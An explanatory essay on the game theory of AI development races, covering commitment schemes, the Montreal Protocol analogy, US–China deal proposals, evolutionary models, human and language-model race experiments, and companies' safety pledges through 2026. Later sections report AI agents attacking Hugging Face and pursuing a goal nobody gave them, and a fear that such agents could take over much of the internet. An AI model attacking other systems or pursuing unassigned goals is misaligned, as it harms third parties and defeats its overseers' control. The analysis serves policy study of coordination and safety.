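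Developers can also make promises that depend on what others do. Suppose a month's delay sets a developer back 4 units but benefits every developer, itself included, by 3. A developer that delays alone ends up 1 unit worse off. If a rival has promised to match each month of delay, the first developer gains 6 units and ends up 2 better off. According to *Combating climate change with matching-commitment agreements*, such promises work only if they are binding. If countries can go back on them, the promises are "cheap talk" and everyone returns to doing the minimum. International law treats treaties as binding by custom, but companies would need a contract, which raises the antitrust problems described earlier.

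Members can make staying outside less attractive by refusing to trade with outsiders. If each member's refusal lowers an outsider's payoff by 1, an outsider facing four members gets 8 instead of 12, so it would rather join and get 11. Once two developers are members, every other developer does better by joining. This assumes that members lose nothing by refusing to trade.

Or members can offer a benefit that they can withhold from outsiders. Economists call this a club good if one member's use leaves no less for the rest. According to *Earth stewardship*, the economist William Nordhaus suggested trade benefits of this kind for countries in a climate agreement. *Reward and punishment in climate change dilemmas* reports that rewards matter most while few parties cooperate, and that the best policy switches to punishment once cooperation has reached a certain level. It adds that punishment is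 very difficult to put into practice in international agreements.

### The Montreal Protocol

The *Montreal Protocol* (1987), which phases out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, used several of these terms. It could take effect only after at least 11 ratifications, from parties that accounted for two thirds of the world's estimated consumption in 1986. *Article 4* (UNEP) required each party to ban imports of the first group of controlled chemicals from countries outside the treaty, starting on 1 January 1990. A country that had not joined could be exempted if it submitted data showing that it followed the treaty's rules.

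The terms also differed between rich and poor countries. For the solvent carbon tetrachloride, the *Montreal Protocol* required producers to cut output to 15% of its 1989 level in 1995 and to zero in 1996. But from 1996 they could still produce up to 15% of the 1989 level to meet the basic needs of developing countries.

Twenty-four countries negotiated the treaty, and every UN member later ratified it. Developed countries phased out the main ozone-depleting chemicals, chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), by 1995, and the rest of the world did so by 2010, according to *Accounting for unintended consequences of resource policy*. Barrett credits the threat of trade sanctions with deterring free-riders and helping to enforce compliance.

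The underlying problem was also unusually easy. Barrett argues that the benefits of a ban so far exceeded its cost that every industrial country would have wanted one even if no other country acted. The treaty still had to win over poorer countries and stop production from moving to non-members. *On the preconditions for large-scale collective action* adds that manufacturers had reasonable substitutes, scientists agreed on the cause, and the public could easily understand a higher risk of skin cancer.

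AI lacks most of these advantages. A company that kept making CFCs gained only a shrinking market, while an AI developer that keeps racing might gain the benefits of being first. Developers have no obvious substitute for a more capable model, and experts disagree widely about the danger. A small country outside the Montreal Protocol could do only limited damage to the ozone layer, but a single careless AI developer might cause a catastrophe for everyone.

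Trade limits would also be harder to apply. Customs officers can stop a shipment of chemicals, but anyone can download a model once its developer has published its weights, the numbers that make it work. Advanced chips are more like CFCs because only a few companies design them and a few factories make them, as Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) points out. But some of those companies are Chinese, so China would lose less from a cut-off than a country that has to import all its chips.

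### What leaders and laggards would need

The Montreal Protocol gave poorer countries extra time to comply, which did little harm to richer ones. In AI, giving a laggard extra time may erase the leader's advantage, while a freeze that preserves that advantage may look to the laggard like permanent defeat. In *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, Friedman describes how this problem arises between the United States and China. The concessions that would attract China, such as access to algorithms and time to catch up, are the ones Washington is most likely to reject. A deal that kept a decisive American lead would look to Beijing like "technologically enforced containment".

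RAND's model of the race can show when a compromise exists. As before, first place is worth 100 and second place 20, and racing lowers each side's payoff by a further amount because of the shared danger. Suppose the leader believes it has an 80% chance of winning a race, while the laggard believes its own chance is 40%. An agreement changes each side's odds of finishing first, perhaps by letting the laggard partly catch up.

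| Shared cost of racing | Lowest odds the leader accepts for itself | Highest leader's odds the laggard accepts |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 49% | 91% |
| 10 | 67.5% | 72.5% |
| 5 | 74% | 66% |

At a cost of 25, the leader expects 59 from racing, so it would accept even a tie, worth 60. The laggard expects 27 from racing, so it would accept a freeze at the leader's estimate of 80%, which gives it 36. At a cost of 10, the leader would reject a tie and the laggard would reject a freeze, but both would accept a partial catch-up. At a cost of 5, no division of the odds satisfies both.

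The two estimates in this example block a deal because they add up to 120%. A freeze takes away only the chance of catching up that a laggard believes it has. If the laggard agreed that its chance was 20%, it would accept a freeze at any positive cost. An honest comparison of capabilities could therefore make a deal easier, unless it also encouraged a last sprint.

A leader would need assurance that it could keep part of its lead, or receive something of equal value, and that inspectors would quickly detect a rival's hidden project. A laggard would need a share of the benefits, proof that the leader was not advancing in secret, and a date or safety test that would end the freeze.

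### Chinese and open-weight developers

If American companies agreed on a framework, Chinese developers would be among the most important outsiders. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* (2026), an essay criticising a proposed deal between the United States and China, gives a rough guess that American AI models are perhaps eight months ahead. Its author is unsure whether that lead will grow or shrink.

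If the members of a framework halved their speed and an outsider eight months behind them kept its pace, the outsider would catch up in 16 months. A framework without the Chinese developers would therefore have little time to achieve much.

But the outsider may also slow down. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, argues in 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* that Chinese progress largely builds on American progress, so slowing American progress would slow China's too. If half the outsider's progress came from copying, and that half slowed along with the leaders, the outsider would need 32 months instead of 16 to erase the eight-month lag.

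Open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights, pose a further problem wherever they come from. A developer cannot recall weights that others have downloaded or monitor how they use them, so any safety test has to come before release. A company whose business depends on publishing weights would have little reason to join a framework that forbade it. It might join one that allowed the release of models below a set level of danger, especially if membership brought it computing power or customers.

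Countries other than the United States and China could also become serious rivals outside the framework. *Blueprint for Multinational AI Development* (2025) argues that they could build competitive models by pooling their computing power, though keeping up would probably take much more investment. It counts 87 of the 100 most-cited AI researchers as coming from or working in these countries. An agreement between the two leading powers would eventually need terms for them too.

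### Threats and inducements

The US and Chinese governments are far from an agreement. In June, Ferguson (2026), a historian at the Hoover Institution, saw little sign of an AI arms control deal. According to China Focus' *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation*, the countries are further apart on AI policy than at any time in the past decade, although their researchers still work together. CISS, a research centre at Tsinghua University, reports that the two governments have announced they will resume official talks on AI.

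*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) describes a form of restraint, called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, that would need no treaty. A state that made an aggressive bid for AI dominance could expect its rivals to sabotage the project. Even a country far behind in AI could threaten sabotage.

To deter a country from accelerating, a threatened attack has to do more than undo its head start. In the RAND example with a shared cost of 10, a country gains 6 by accelerating alone. If its rival had an even chance of stopping the project and returning both sides to their earlier positions, the country would still gain 3 on average, so it would try. To deter it, a successful attack would also have to inflict a loss of more than 6. If the chance of success were only 20%, that loss would have to exceed 24, and a more destructive attack is more likely to start a war.

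According to the Longterm Wiki, critics at three research organisations doubt that states could observe each other's projects well enough, and they worry about unclear red lines and escalation. Supporters answer that the threat of sabotage already exists and could lead to agreements on inspection. Sabotage could at best stop a bid for dominance, and it gives nobody a reason to do more safety work on the systems that remain.

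The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* (2026) relies on rewards to bring countries in and threats to keep them in. Under its "Plan A", the United States and China would delay superintelligence until about 2040, publish their AI research and let other companies and countries catch up. According to Astral Codex Ten, China would prefer an enforced tie because it would be losing the race. Other countries would get data centres, access to the models and a share of the wealth in return for following the rules. Inspectors would track an estimated 98.5% of AI chips, and a secret project using the rest would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage.

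Each side would be able to destroy the other's new data centres, as a deterrent against a breach. The United States might build its centres in Mongolia and China might build its in Canada, where the rival could destroy them without bloodshed. 80,000 Hours reports that Kokotajlo and his colleagues give the plan, or something like it, a 5% to 20% chance of happening.

Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* doubts that either country would carry out this threat. If the United States cheated and China destroyed its data centres, the United States would destroy China's in return. Suppose China would lose 40 units of value from this exchange and 200 from a catastrophe. Leaving aside the harm from finishing second, China would strike only if it thought the renewed race raised the chance of catastrophe by more than 20 percentage points. The exchange would also weaken China's relative position,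 cutting its computing power from about half of America's to a tenth.

A failed deal could also be worse than no deal. Forethought notes that computing power would grow about 100-fold by 2033 and another 100-fold by 2040 while the deal held back software progress. If each tenfold increase made runaway self-improvement about five times faster, by the plan's estimate, a collapse in 2040 would set off self-improvement roughly 600 times faster than a collapse in 2030 would. Forethought leans towards limiting hardware growth first and allowing slow software progress, because governments could more easily add computing power later than destroy it.

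*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that the plan has no procedure for settling disputes before the two sides resort to destruction. Radar can detect a missile launch, but to judge whether an AI project is dangerous, countries would have to rely on experts who disagree. The essay also questions whether China expects to fall behind. Kokotajlo replied that if China did catch up, the United States would have more reason to want a deal, because the side falling behind usually has more reason to want one. This is plausible, but when both sides are optimistic, as in the example above, neither may think it is falling behind.

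Another objection is that a country could sign and cheat even if its secret project had little chance of winning. The plan puts that chance below 10%, but a reader of the AI Futures Project blog pointed out that China would benefit from slowing the United States whether or not its secret project succeeded. Inspections would have to verify that both sides slowed down, not just that neither could win in secret.

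Kokotajlo now thinks the United States should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match the rules. That would avoid waiting for a treaty and show China that the restraint was real. It would also give up some bargaining power, since China would already benefit from the added safety without having promised anything. A domestic rule that loosened automatically if China failed to match it by a set date would preserve some of that power.

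### Whether safety gains value as more take part

Young (2025) argues more hopefully in *Who's Driving?* that AI safety has network effects, meaning that shared investments become more valuable to each developer as more developers take part. If these effects were strong enough, developers would want to join a large framework without threats.

The paper's formula supports the claim only weakly. A developer receives μ*K* from a pool of shared knowledge *K* whether or not it contributes, and a developer that shares its work gets an additional φ*K*. Young suggests 0.1 for φ. If μ were 1, a developer that shared nothing would still get 91% of what a contributor gets from the pool. The reinforcing effect comes entirely from the small bonus, because contributions to the pool are otherwise simply added together.

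The argument that cooperation can last also depends little on the bonus. One of Young's conditions is that future punishment at least cancels the private gain from defecting, which is enough to deter defection with or without network effects. The proof is only a sketch, and it assumes that everyone sees every breach, although the model's audits catch only 80% of them. The payoffs also leave out catastrophe. Young acknowledges that the framework does not yet deal adequately with new entrants or rival blocs.

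Barrett's model gives a better test, since it allows members to benefit more than outsiders from each other's work. Suppose a developer gives up 10 to take part, and each member's work is worth 3 to every member and 2 to every outsider. With ten developers, an agreement among four would not grow, because a fifth would get 5 by joining and 8 by staying out. Once eight have joined, a ninth would get 17 by joining and 16 by staying out. If all ten are members, each gets 20 and would get 18 by leaving. A clause requiring at least eight members could therefore move the group from a small agreement to one that includes all ten.

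So Young's claim can be true, but only if the group is large enough and members can withhold a substantial part of the benefit from outsiders. With six developers, the number that signed the White House Accord, the agreement in this example would stay at four members.

An outsider that lacks safety research endangers the members as well as itself, so members would do better to publish most safety methods and reserve computing power, customers or a share of the profits for those who join. However, Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues warn in *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* that some safety advances also make AI more capable, so publishing them could help an outsider catch up.

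## How people and AI models behave in race games

The models described so far mostly assume that developers know the payoffs and work out their best choice. Real decision-makers also copy what has worked for others, react to their rivals and make mistakes. Researchers have studied this behaviour with evolutionary models, such as the earlier one of users, developers and regulators, and with experiments in which people or language models play a simplified AI race.

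### A race among imitators

*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) models 100 developers who race in pairs and tend to copy whoever earns more. In each round, safe work advances a developer by one step and costs it 1, while unsafe work advances it by 1.5 steps and costs nothing. The two developers share a market income of 4 per round in proportion to their speed, and the first to finish wins a much larger prize. Some developers always work safely, some always work unsafely, and others reciprocate by starting safely and then copying their rival's previous move. A developer that always works unsafely loses everything with probability *p*.

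When the finish line is near, the prize matters far more than the income from each round, and reciprocity fails. A reciprocating developer racing against an unsafe one falls half a step behind in the first round. Both then advance at the same speed, so the reciprocating developer never catches up and the unsafe one wins the whole prize.

In a short race, an unsafe developer loses its prize with probability *p*. If two safe developers each earn 1 per round, two unsafe ones each earn 1.5(1 − *p*), because they finish in two thirds of the time. An unsafe developer racing a safe one earns 3(1 − *p*), and the safe one earns nothing. Two safe developers earn more than two unsafe ones if *p* is above one third. But safety tends to spread only if it earns more in a population split evenly between the two strategies, which requires 1 + 0 > 4.5(1 − *p*), or *p* above about 78%.

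| Risk of disaster | What earns a pair more | What spreads |
|---|---|---|
| Below 33% | Unsafe work | Unsafe work |
| 33% to 78% | Safe work | Unsafe work |
| Above 78% | Safe work | Safe work |

The upper boundary rises to 94% when each race has five developers instead of two, because a larger group is more likely to include an unsafe developer that wins.

The lower boundary depends on counting earnings per round, which assumes that developers can start another race as soon as one ends. If they raced only once for a prize of fixed value, a pair would earn more by working safely at almost any level of risk.

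When the finish line is distant, income from each round matters more than the prize. A reciprocating developer is then at a disadvantage only in the first round, and an unsafe rival gains little by exploiting it. With the values above and no chance of public exposure, reciprocity tends to spread against unsafe work if the risk of disaster is above 25%, while unconditional safety tends to do so only if the risk is above 64%.

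*Modelling the Safety and Surveillance of the AI Race* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019), which uses an earlier version of the model, concludes that reciprocity can work in a long race even when monitoring is weak. Weak monitoring means that a developer working unsafely is unlikely to be exposed and lose that round's income. Developers in the model always see each other's previous move, so the result does not apply to breaches that rivals cannot detect. The paper also warns that announcing the imminent arrival of AGI could speed up the race and reduce safety, because developers in the model who believed it would act as if the finish line were near.

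### Rewards, penalties and promises

*Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2020) models a race in which safe developers can slow down an unsafe rival or speed up a safe one, though doing either also slows their own progress. A developer might punish an unsafe rival by reporting its misconduct, or reward a safe one by sharing knowledge or staff.

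Penalties reduce unsafe work in the middle range of risk, where two developers earn more if both work safely but unsafe work still spreads. They can help even if the punisher loses as much speed as its target. In the extreme case, a penalty stops both developers, which keeps the unsafe one from reaching the prize. But penalties that slow the target a lot and the punisher only a little also suppress unsafe work at low risk, where two developers would earn more if both worked unsafely. Han and colleagues call this over-regulation.

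The calculation counts only the developers' earnings. If unsafe work also harmed users or bystanders, a penalty that looked excessive in the model could be justified. The model therefore shows how a rule can cost developers more than it saves them, and so fail the participation condition for them, but it can't show that the rule harms society.

Rewards avoid over-regulation in the model, but developers that give them remain rare. A safe developer that accepts help without giving any always does better than one that helps others. Rewards can still help safe work displace unsafe work if the recipient gains more speed than the giver loses. In one example, where the recipient gains 3 steps per round and the giver loses 1.5, developers that give rewards tend to spread against unsafe ones when the risk is above 44%. The threshold is 78% for safe developers that don't give rewards. Others soon copy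 the safe developers that accept help without giving any, and unsafe work can return. Han and colleagues recommend rewards when the risk is unknown and penalties when it is clearly high.

In *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development*, Han, Lenaerts and colleagues (2021) let each pair of developers agree in advance to work safely. A developer that breaks its promise risks a penalty, but one that refuses to promise can work unsafely without being penalised. When risk is low, most developers openly refuse. When risk is in the lower part of the middle range, the most successful strategy is to promise safety, keep the promise and punish a partner that breaks it. The results are similar when a regulator imposes the penalty. If penalties are too weak, developers that make false promises survive.

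A developer that refuses to promise gains no advantage over these developers, because they work unsafely when they have no agreement. This avoids the problem in Barrett's treaties, where outsiders benefit from members' restraint. But it relies on each developer facing one rival at a time. A real company usually has several rivals, and it can't train the same model carefully for those that have signed and carelessly for those that haven't. One strong outsider could therefore cause every member to abandon its safety work.

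### People in a two-player race

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han, July 2026) tested a similar race on people. Of the 471 participants recruited through the online platform Prolific, 340 completed the experiment, 27 failed a test of the rules, and most of the others ran out of time.

Each participant played a company racing one other company. A safe choice advanced the player by 1 step and an unsafe choice by 1.5. Each round used the payoffs of the Deadlock game described earlier, so an unsafe choice always earned more in the short run. A race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each round, which makes nine rounds on average. The player with more steps won 100 units, and tied players got 50 each. After every round, players could see both sides' choices, earnings, progress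 and accumulated risk.

Unsafe choices raised a player's risk of a setback, which wiped out everything the player had earned in the race. The risk was the share of rounds in which the player had chosen unsafely, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10%, 60% or 90%. Only a winner or a tied player could suffer a setback. Participants received £2 for taking part and a bonus of up to £5. The 100-unit prize was worth £2.

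The rules give these average earnings, in units, for players who never change their choice:

| Maximum risk | Both safe | Unsafe against safe | Safe against unsafe | Both unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 109.4 | 5.4 | 61.2 |
| 60% | 59 | 48.6 | 5.4 | 27.2 |
| 90% | 59 | 12.2 | 5.4 | 6.8 |

If these were the only two strategies, the 10% version would be a Deadlock and the other two would be Stag Hunts. But players could also mix safe and unsafe choices, which made it harder to keep playing safe. Against a rival that always played safe, one unsafe choice was enough to win. In a nine-round race with a maximum risk of 90%, that choice carried only a 10% risk and raised average earnings from 59 to 99.4.

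Before collecting data, the researchers predicted that people would be more careful at a maximum risk of 90% than at 60%. They found almost no difference. From the second round on, participants chose unsafely 55.8% of the time at 60% and 56.4% at 90%, a gap of about 0.03 standard deviations. A separate test of participants' willingness to gamble also did not predict their choices in the race.

When the maximum risk was 10%, unsafe choices were more common, at 64.0%. The differences from the other two groups were 0.34 and 0.32 standard deviations, both just statistically significant. This is weak evidence that people responded to the risk. The researchers added the 10% group later, and 69% of its members were South African, compared with 23% of the 60% group. The differences were no longer significant when the analysis controlled for nationality, sex, age and attitude to risk, and accounted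 for paired players influencing each other.

The clearest pattern was reciprocity. The odds that a participant would choose unsafely were about 2.4 times as high if their rival had just done so, which would raise a 50% chance to about 70%. The estimate depends on the method, however. For participants who had just chosen safely, the odds were 1.9 times as high in the main analysis, but only 1.3 times as high when the researchers allowed each pair its own underlying rate of unsafe choices. The smaller effect narrowly missed statistical significance.

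The evidence on falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. After a round in which both players had chosen safely, each step a participant was behind raised the odds of an unsafe choice by about a third. This result was only just significant, and it was not significant when the analysis excluded participants' first choices. After choosing unsafely themselves, participants were instead estimated to be more likely to do so again if they were ahead. When the previous round's choices are ignored, participants who were ahead were, if anything, slightly more likely to choose unsafely. One explanation is that people who like taking risks get ahead by doing so, which could hide a real tendency to take risks when behind.

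Participants who chose unsafely in the first round also had about 1.3 times the odds of doing so later, but this association weakened once the analysis included what had happened since. The researchers did not plan these analyses of race history in advance, and they caution against reading them as proof of cause and effect.

They also compared the results with an evolutionary model that included players who start unsafely and then reciprocate. When players strongly favour successful strategies, the model predicts unsafe choices about 98% of the time when the maximum risk is 60%, but 2% when it is 90%. People showed no such drop. The model fitted the data best when its players often copied less successful strategies and tried new ones at random, so the fit only modestly supports its account of how people behave.

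### Language models in the same race

In August 2026, Pham, Dao-Sy and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, had seven language models play the two-player race against copies of themselves, with 30 races per model. The models were OpenAI's GPT-5-nano and GPT-5.4-nano, three of Google's Gemini Flash models, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5. Pham and colleagues report these rates of unsafe choices for five of the models, shown here beside the human rates from the second round on:

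| Maximum risk | People | Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | Gemini-3-Flash | Gemini-3.5-Flash-Lite | GPT-5.4-nano | GPT-5-nano |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 64.0% | 100.0% | 100.0% | 83.8% | 57.7% | 12.3% |
| 60% | 55.8% | 80.1% | 72.3% | 70.8% | 49.6% | 15.1% |
| 90% | 56.4% | 69.9% | 53.9% | 62.6% | 56.7% | 14.5% |

Over the first five rounds, Claude Sonnet 5 chose the unsafe option 22% of the time and Claude Opus 5 chose it 33% of the time. Opus chose it in almost every round when the risk was lowest and almost never when the risk was highest.

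The "extreme policies" in the paper's subtitle are narrow, almost fixed patterns of play, which can be cautious as well as reckless. Pham and colleagues sorted the first five rounds of each player's race into 11 common patterns, leaving out about 13% that fitted none of them. People used all 11, while 95% of GPT-5-nano's games fell into three mostly safe patterns and all of Claude Opus 5's fell into two. GPT-5.4-nano was the exception, since about half of its games fitted no common pattern. Some of this contrast is expected, because the study compared hundreds of different people with repeated runs of each model.

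The models also reacted to different things. A rival's previous move was the best predictor of people's choices and of Claude Sonnet 5's. For GPT-5-nano, the gap between the players mattered more. A model can also match people's average without being a good stand-in for them. GPT-5.4-nano averaged 54% over the first five rounds, close to people's 56%, but its rival's previous move did little to predict its choices.

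The models' choices depended far more on their instructions than people's choices did on their own attitudes to risk. When the prompt described a company's executive as very willing to take risks instead of very cautious, the rate of unsafe choices rose by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. A company using such models to make decisions might therefore get careful or reckless advice depending on how it described itself.

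Pham and colleagues also ran races with three, four and five players, using only the two OpenAI models. The rates of unsafe choices were:

| Number of players | GPT-5-nano | GPT-5.4-nano |
|---|---|---|
| Three | 16.2% | 83.7% |
| Four | 26.8% | 87.0% |
| Five | 21.9% | 84.0% |

Neither GPT-5-nano nor GPT-5.4-nano became steadily more reckless as the number of players grew. The payoffs and the length of the prompt also changed with the number of players, so the study can't isolate the effect of competition. GPT-5-nano chose unsafely 33% of the time when it was last and 20% when it was leading, while GPT-5.4-nano's rate stayed between 84% and 87% in every position.

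A model may choose a move without understanding the game. Pham and colleagues tested this with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small model that was not among the seven. It recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time, but correctly worked out how a move changed the state of the race only 22% of the time and calculated expected payoffs correctly 17% of the time. They also replaced the words "safe" and "unsafe" with the letters P and Q and varied the story describing the race. The story affected Qwen's choices when P meant safe, but not when Q did. The seven models may not share these failures, but without a similar test of each one, their choices are weak evidence of deliberate strategy.

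### Private risk and shared catastrophe

In the experiments and the basic evolutionary model, the player that creates a risk bears it. Han and colleagues argue in their work on incentives that AI risk falls more on individual developers or users than climate risk does. That may be true of a failed product, but an AI catastrophe could harm everyone.

In the human experiment, the loser of a race faced no setback, so losing protected a player's earnings. Suppose that, in a nine-round race with a maximum risk of 90%, a player starts with the safe option and then copies a rival that always chooses the unsafe one. The player finishes half a step behind and keeps 16.6 units. If it chose the unsafe option from the start, it would tie and keep only 6.8 on average. If the winner's setback also wiped out the loser's earnings, the 16.6 would fall to about 1.7 on average, and holding back would no longer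 protect the player. The same is true in Tan's model, where a disaster harms the follower as much as the leader.

Sharing the danger has a similar effect in the evolutionary model of a long race. If a disaster destroys both developers' earnings, reciprocity spreads only when the risk is above 50%, instead of 25%. The thresholds for a short race do not change, because a safe developer that loses the prize has few earnings for a disaster to destroy.

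The experiment may understate how much risk real developers would take, since they would bear only part of the harm from a catastrophe. But people may also gamble more freely with a £2 prize than with a company or their lives. The 56% rate of unsafe choices is therefore a poor guide to how often real developers would cut corners. The finding that people reciprocate is more likely to apply outside the experiment, because researchers have often seen similar behaviour in repeated prisoner's dilemmas.

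Companies also have boards, investors, employees and lawyers, and they rarely face winner-takes-all contests. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* notes that existing models focus largely on such contests and suggests studying how shared safety testing and profit-sharing change incentives.

Participants in the human experiment could not talk to each other, make binding promises or punish a rival except by choosing unsafely themselves. The experiment therefore tested a race without a safety framework. The researchers suggest adding monitoring, commitments, liability or a coordinated slowdown. If participants could vote on such rules and then choose in each round whether to follow them, researchers could see whether they expected to gain from the framework and whether they complied with it. The game would also be closer to the problem AI developers face if a setback wiped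 out both players' earnings.

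## What AI companies have agreed to since 2023

Unlike the players in that experiment, real AI developers can talk to each other, make promises and ask for laws. Since 2023 they have agreed to test their systems, publish safety policies and admit auditors. By early December 2026 they had not agreed on any limit on how fast they develop AI.

### The 2023 letter and the Seoul commitments

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks, published an open letter asking all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. The letter said that outsiders should be able to verify the pause, that it should include all key developers, and that governments should impose a moratorium if the developers did not act quickly. No leading developer paused. Elon Musk, who signed the letter, founded a new AI developer,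 xAI, the same year.

The pause would have hurt some developers much more than others. OpenAI already had GPT-4, so it would have paused while its rivals spent six months catching up. Under the letter's terms, OpenAI would have received nothing in return, and a developer that secretly kept training would have faced no penalty.

Amodei thinks a pause made little sense in 2023 because developers could not have used it well. Models at the time could not act coherently in the world or deceive anyone in a significant way, and he compares studying their safety to studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. In Gan's model, delay has no value to the labs unless safety researchers learn from it. If Amodei is right, even an enforceable pause would have failed the participation condition then. He argues that researchers can learn far more from today's models, and that an extra year or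 two could greatly reduce the danger.

Milder promises attracted more support. In July 2023, seven companies told the White House that they would test their models before release and share information about risks. In its June 2026 blueprint for a federal law, OpenAI counted such commitments among the existing building blocks of a safety framework.

In May 2024, 16 companies, including China's Zhipu AI, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul. Each promised that by February 2025 it would publish a safety framework defining intolerable levels of risk. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risk below those levels.

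The last promise could have been very expensive if taken literally. But each company set its own thresholds and judged whether it had crossed them, so in practice complying meant writing a document. Several signatories missed the deadline and faced only criticism. The commitments did make it normal for leading developers to publish safety policies, which gave legislators a basis for legislation.

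### Promises that depend on rivals

Some of these policies later made a company's restraint depend on what its competitors do. In April 2025 OpenAI revised its *Preparedness Framework*, which covers severe risks. OpenAI may now adjust its own requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It must first confirm that the risks have changed, publicly announce the adjustment, and judge that it does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.

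The clause is a form of reciprocity, which can sustain restraint between two developers that deal with each other repeatedly. Reciprocity works less well among several developers. If every developer had such a clause, one company's careless release could allow all the others to lower their standards to its level. OpenAI's third condition guards against this, but OpenAI decides whether it has met the condition.

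In the first version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, in 2023, Anthropic promised to pause training if a model's capabilities exceeded what the company's safeguards could handle. In version 3.0, from February 2026, it dropped that promise as a general commitment. The new version separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and relies more on published risk reports and safety goals. Anthropic argues that if careful developers stopped while others continued, the least careful would set the pace and the world might be less safe.

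Gan's results partly support this. In Gan's model, a lab that slows down alone achieves about a quarter of the risk reduction of a common rule and gives up nearly all its chance of the prize. A promise to give up that much was never very credible. But the old policy also gave employees, customers and rivals a clear standard to hold Anthropic to, and Gan's calculation leaves out any pressure the policy put on other developers to match it.

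In 2026 the Anthropic Institute, the company's research group on the effects of AI, wrote that Anthropic would expect to slow or temporarily pause if other leading developers verifiably did so. But if every developer made the same statement, all of them could keep racing without breaking their word, because each would be waiting for the others. To slow down, they would need a common starting date or a developer willing to go first, and someone to verify that the rest had slowed down too.

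Promises that do not depend on rivals can also be hard to enforce. OpenAI has pledged to pause development if a system reaches the "critical" risk level in the company's own policy. After its agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, several outside experts thought the incident might have crossed that threshold, according to Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*. OpenAI did not confirm whether it had, but it deactivated and encrypted the unreleased model involved and restricted researchers' access to it. That may have been a reasonable response, but a company that decides for itself whether it must pause has the strongest incentive to decide against it when a pause would most harm its business.

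### July and August 2026: a petition and an unpublished rulebook

The employees' petition, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), appeared later that month. It lists 1,171 signatories, including Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for pacing automated AI research.

The petition did not ask any company to slow down. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network told Nolan that the signatories he had spoken to wanted the option to pause later, with a third party's support, rather than a pause now.

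Signing therefore required almost nothing of a company, which made no promise it could later break. The petition was valuable for what the signatories learned about each other. John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines, signed because it helps establish "common knowledge" that coordination may become necessary. Such knowledge helps developers if they are in a stag hunt, but not if they are in a prisoner's dilemma. Schulman also wanted the labs to start designing coordination mechanisms themselves before the government became involved.

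The government showed that it could keep a model off the market. In June it applied export controls to Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and the company suspended both models for several weeks. OpenAI had to delay the full release of GPT-5.6 and divide it into restricted tiers. On 4 August OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and others met at the White House and agreed to a voluntary framework for government review of frontier models, as Fortune (2026) reported. The administration did not plan to publish the framework.

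The Center for American Progress puts the word "voluntary" in quotation marks. After June, a developer that refused a review had reason to fear losing access to its customers, perhaps for weeks. This is probably a larger penalty than any other arrangement from these years has threatened. But because the rules are secret, customers and rivals cannot tell whether a developer has complied, so reputation cannot help to enforce them. Smaller labs that were not at the meeting were unhappy because they might have to meet thresholds that only their larger competitors knew.

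### September 2026: company leaders endorse a slower pace

On 12 September Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He wrote that he had changed his mind about slowing down because AI had begun to speed up its own development and because the Hugging Face attack had shown a group of agents pursuing a goal nobody had given them. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group could take over much of the internet.

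*AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that Musk responded an hour later, writing "Dario is right." Altman agreed early that afternoon that developers need to pace the frontier, and Hassabis said that evening that the direction was correct but the details needed work.

These endorsements required very little, because nobody had defined how slow was slow enough. Amodei made one promise that did not depend on anyone else, to admit embedded evaluators to Anthropic. According to ABC News, they would have offices, badges and company laptops. Altman said OpenAI would do the same. Evaluators may discover embarrassing problems and could leak trade secrets, but a company that admits them can show its rivals that it is keeping an agreement. No such agreement existed yet.

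David Sacks, a former Trump administration official, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. He wrote that refusing would show they were only after "regulatory capture", meaning rules that favour the companies they regulate. But refusing would not distinguish a sincere developer from one that was bluffing. In a stag hunt, where each party benefits from cooperating only if the others do too, both would refuse to slow down alone. A joint slowdown would be a better test of sincerity, but antitrust law makes that risky without the government's help.

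Amodei wrote that if American companies slowed by more than their lead over Chinese projects, those projects would pull ahead. The rough estimate given earlier put that lead at eight months, less than the extra year or two he hopes to gain. By his reasoning, the full benefit requires China to slow down too, either by agreement or because it has less American progress to copy.

### The White House Accord on Super Intelligence

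President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September, together with executives of five AI developers (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI) and the chip designer Nvidia. "Super intelligence" is the term Trump has told federal agencies to use for AI in general. The Accord has four layers:

1. Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment (how far it does what its developer intends) during training and deployment. They cover cyberattacks and biological and chemical threats, and companies should make sure their models do not hack into other systems.
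2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes the problems they reveal.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from the internal teams and the outside auditor, and sees that the company acts on them.

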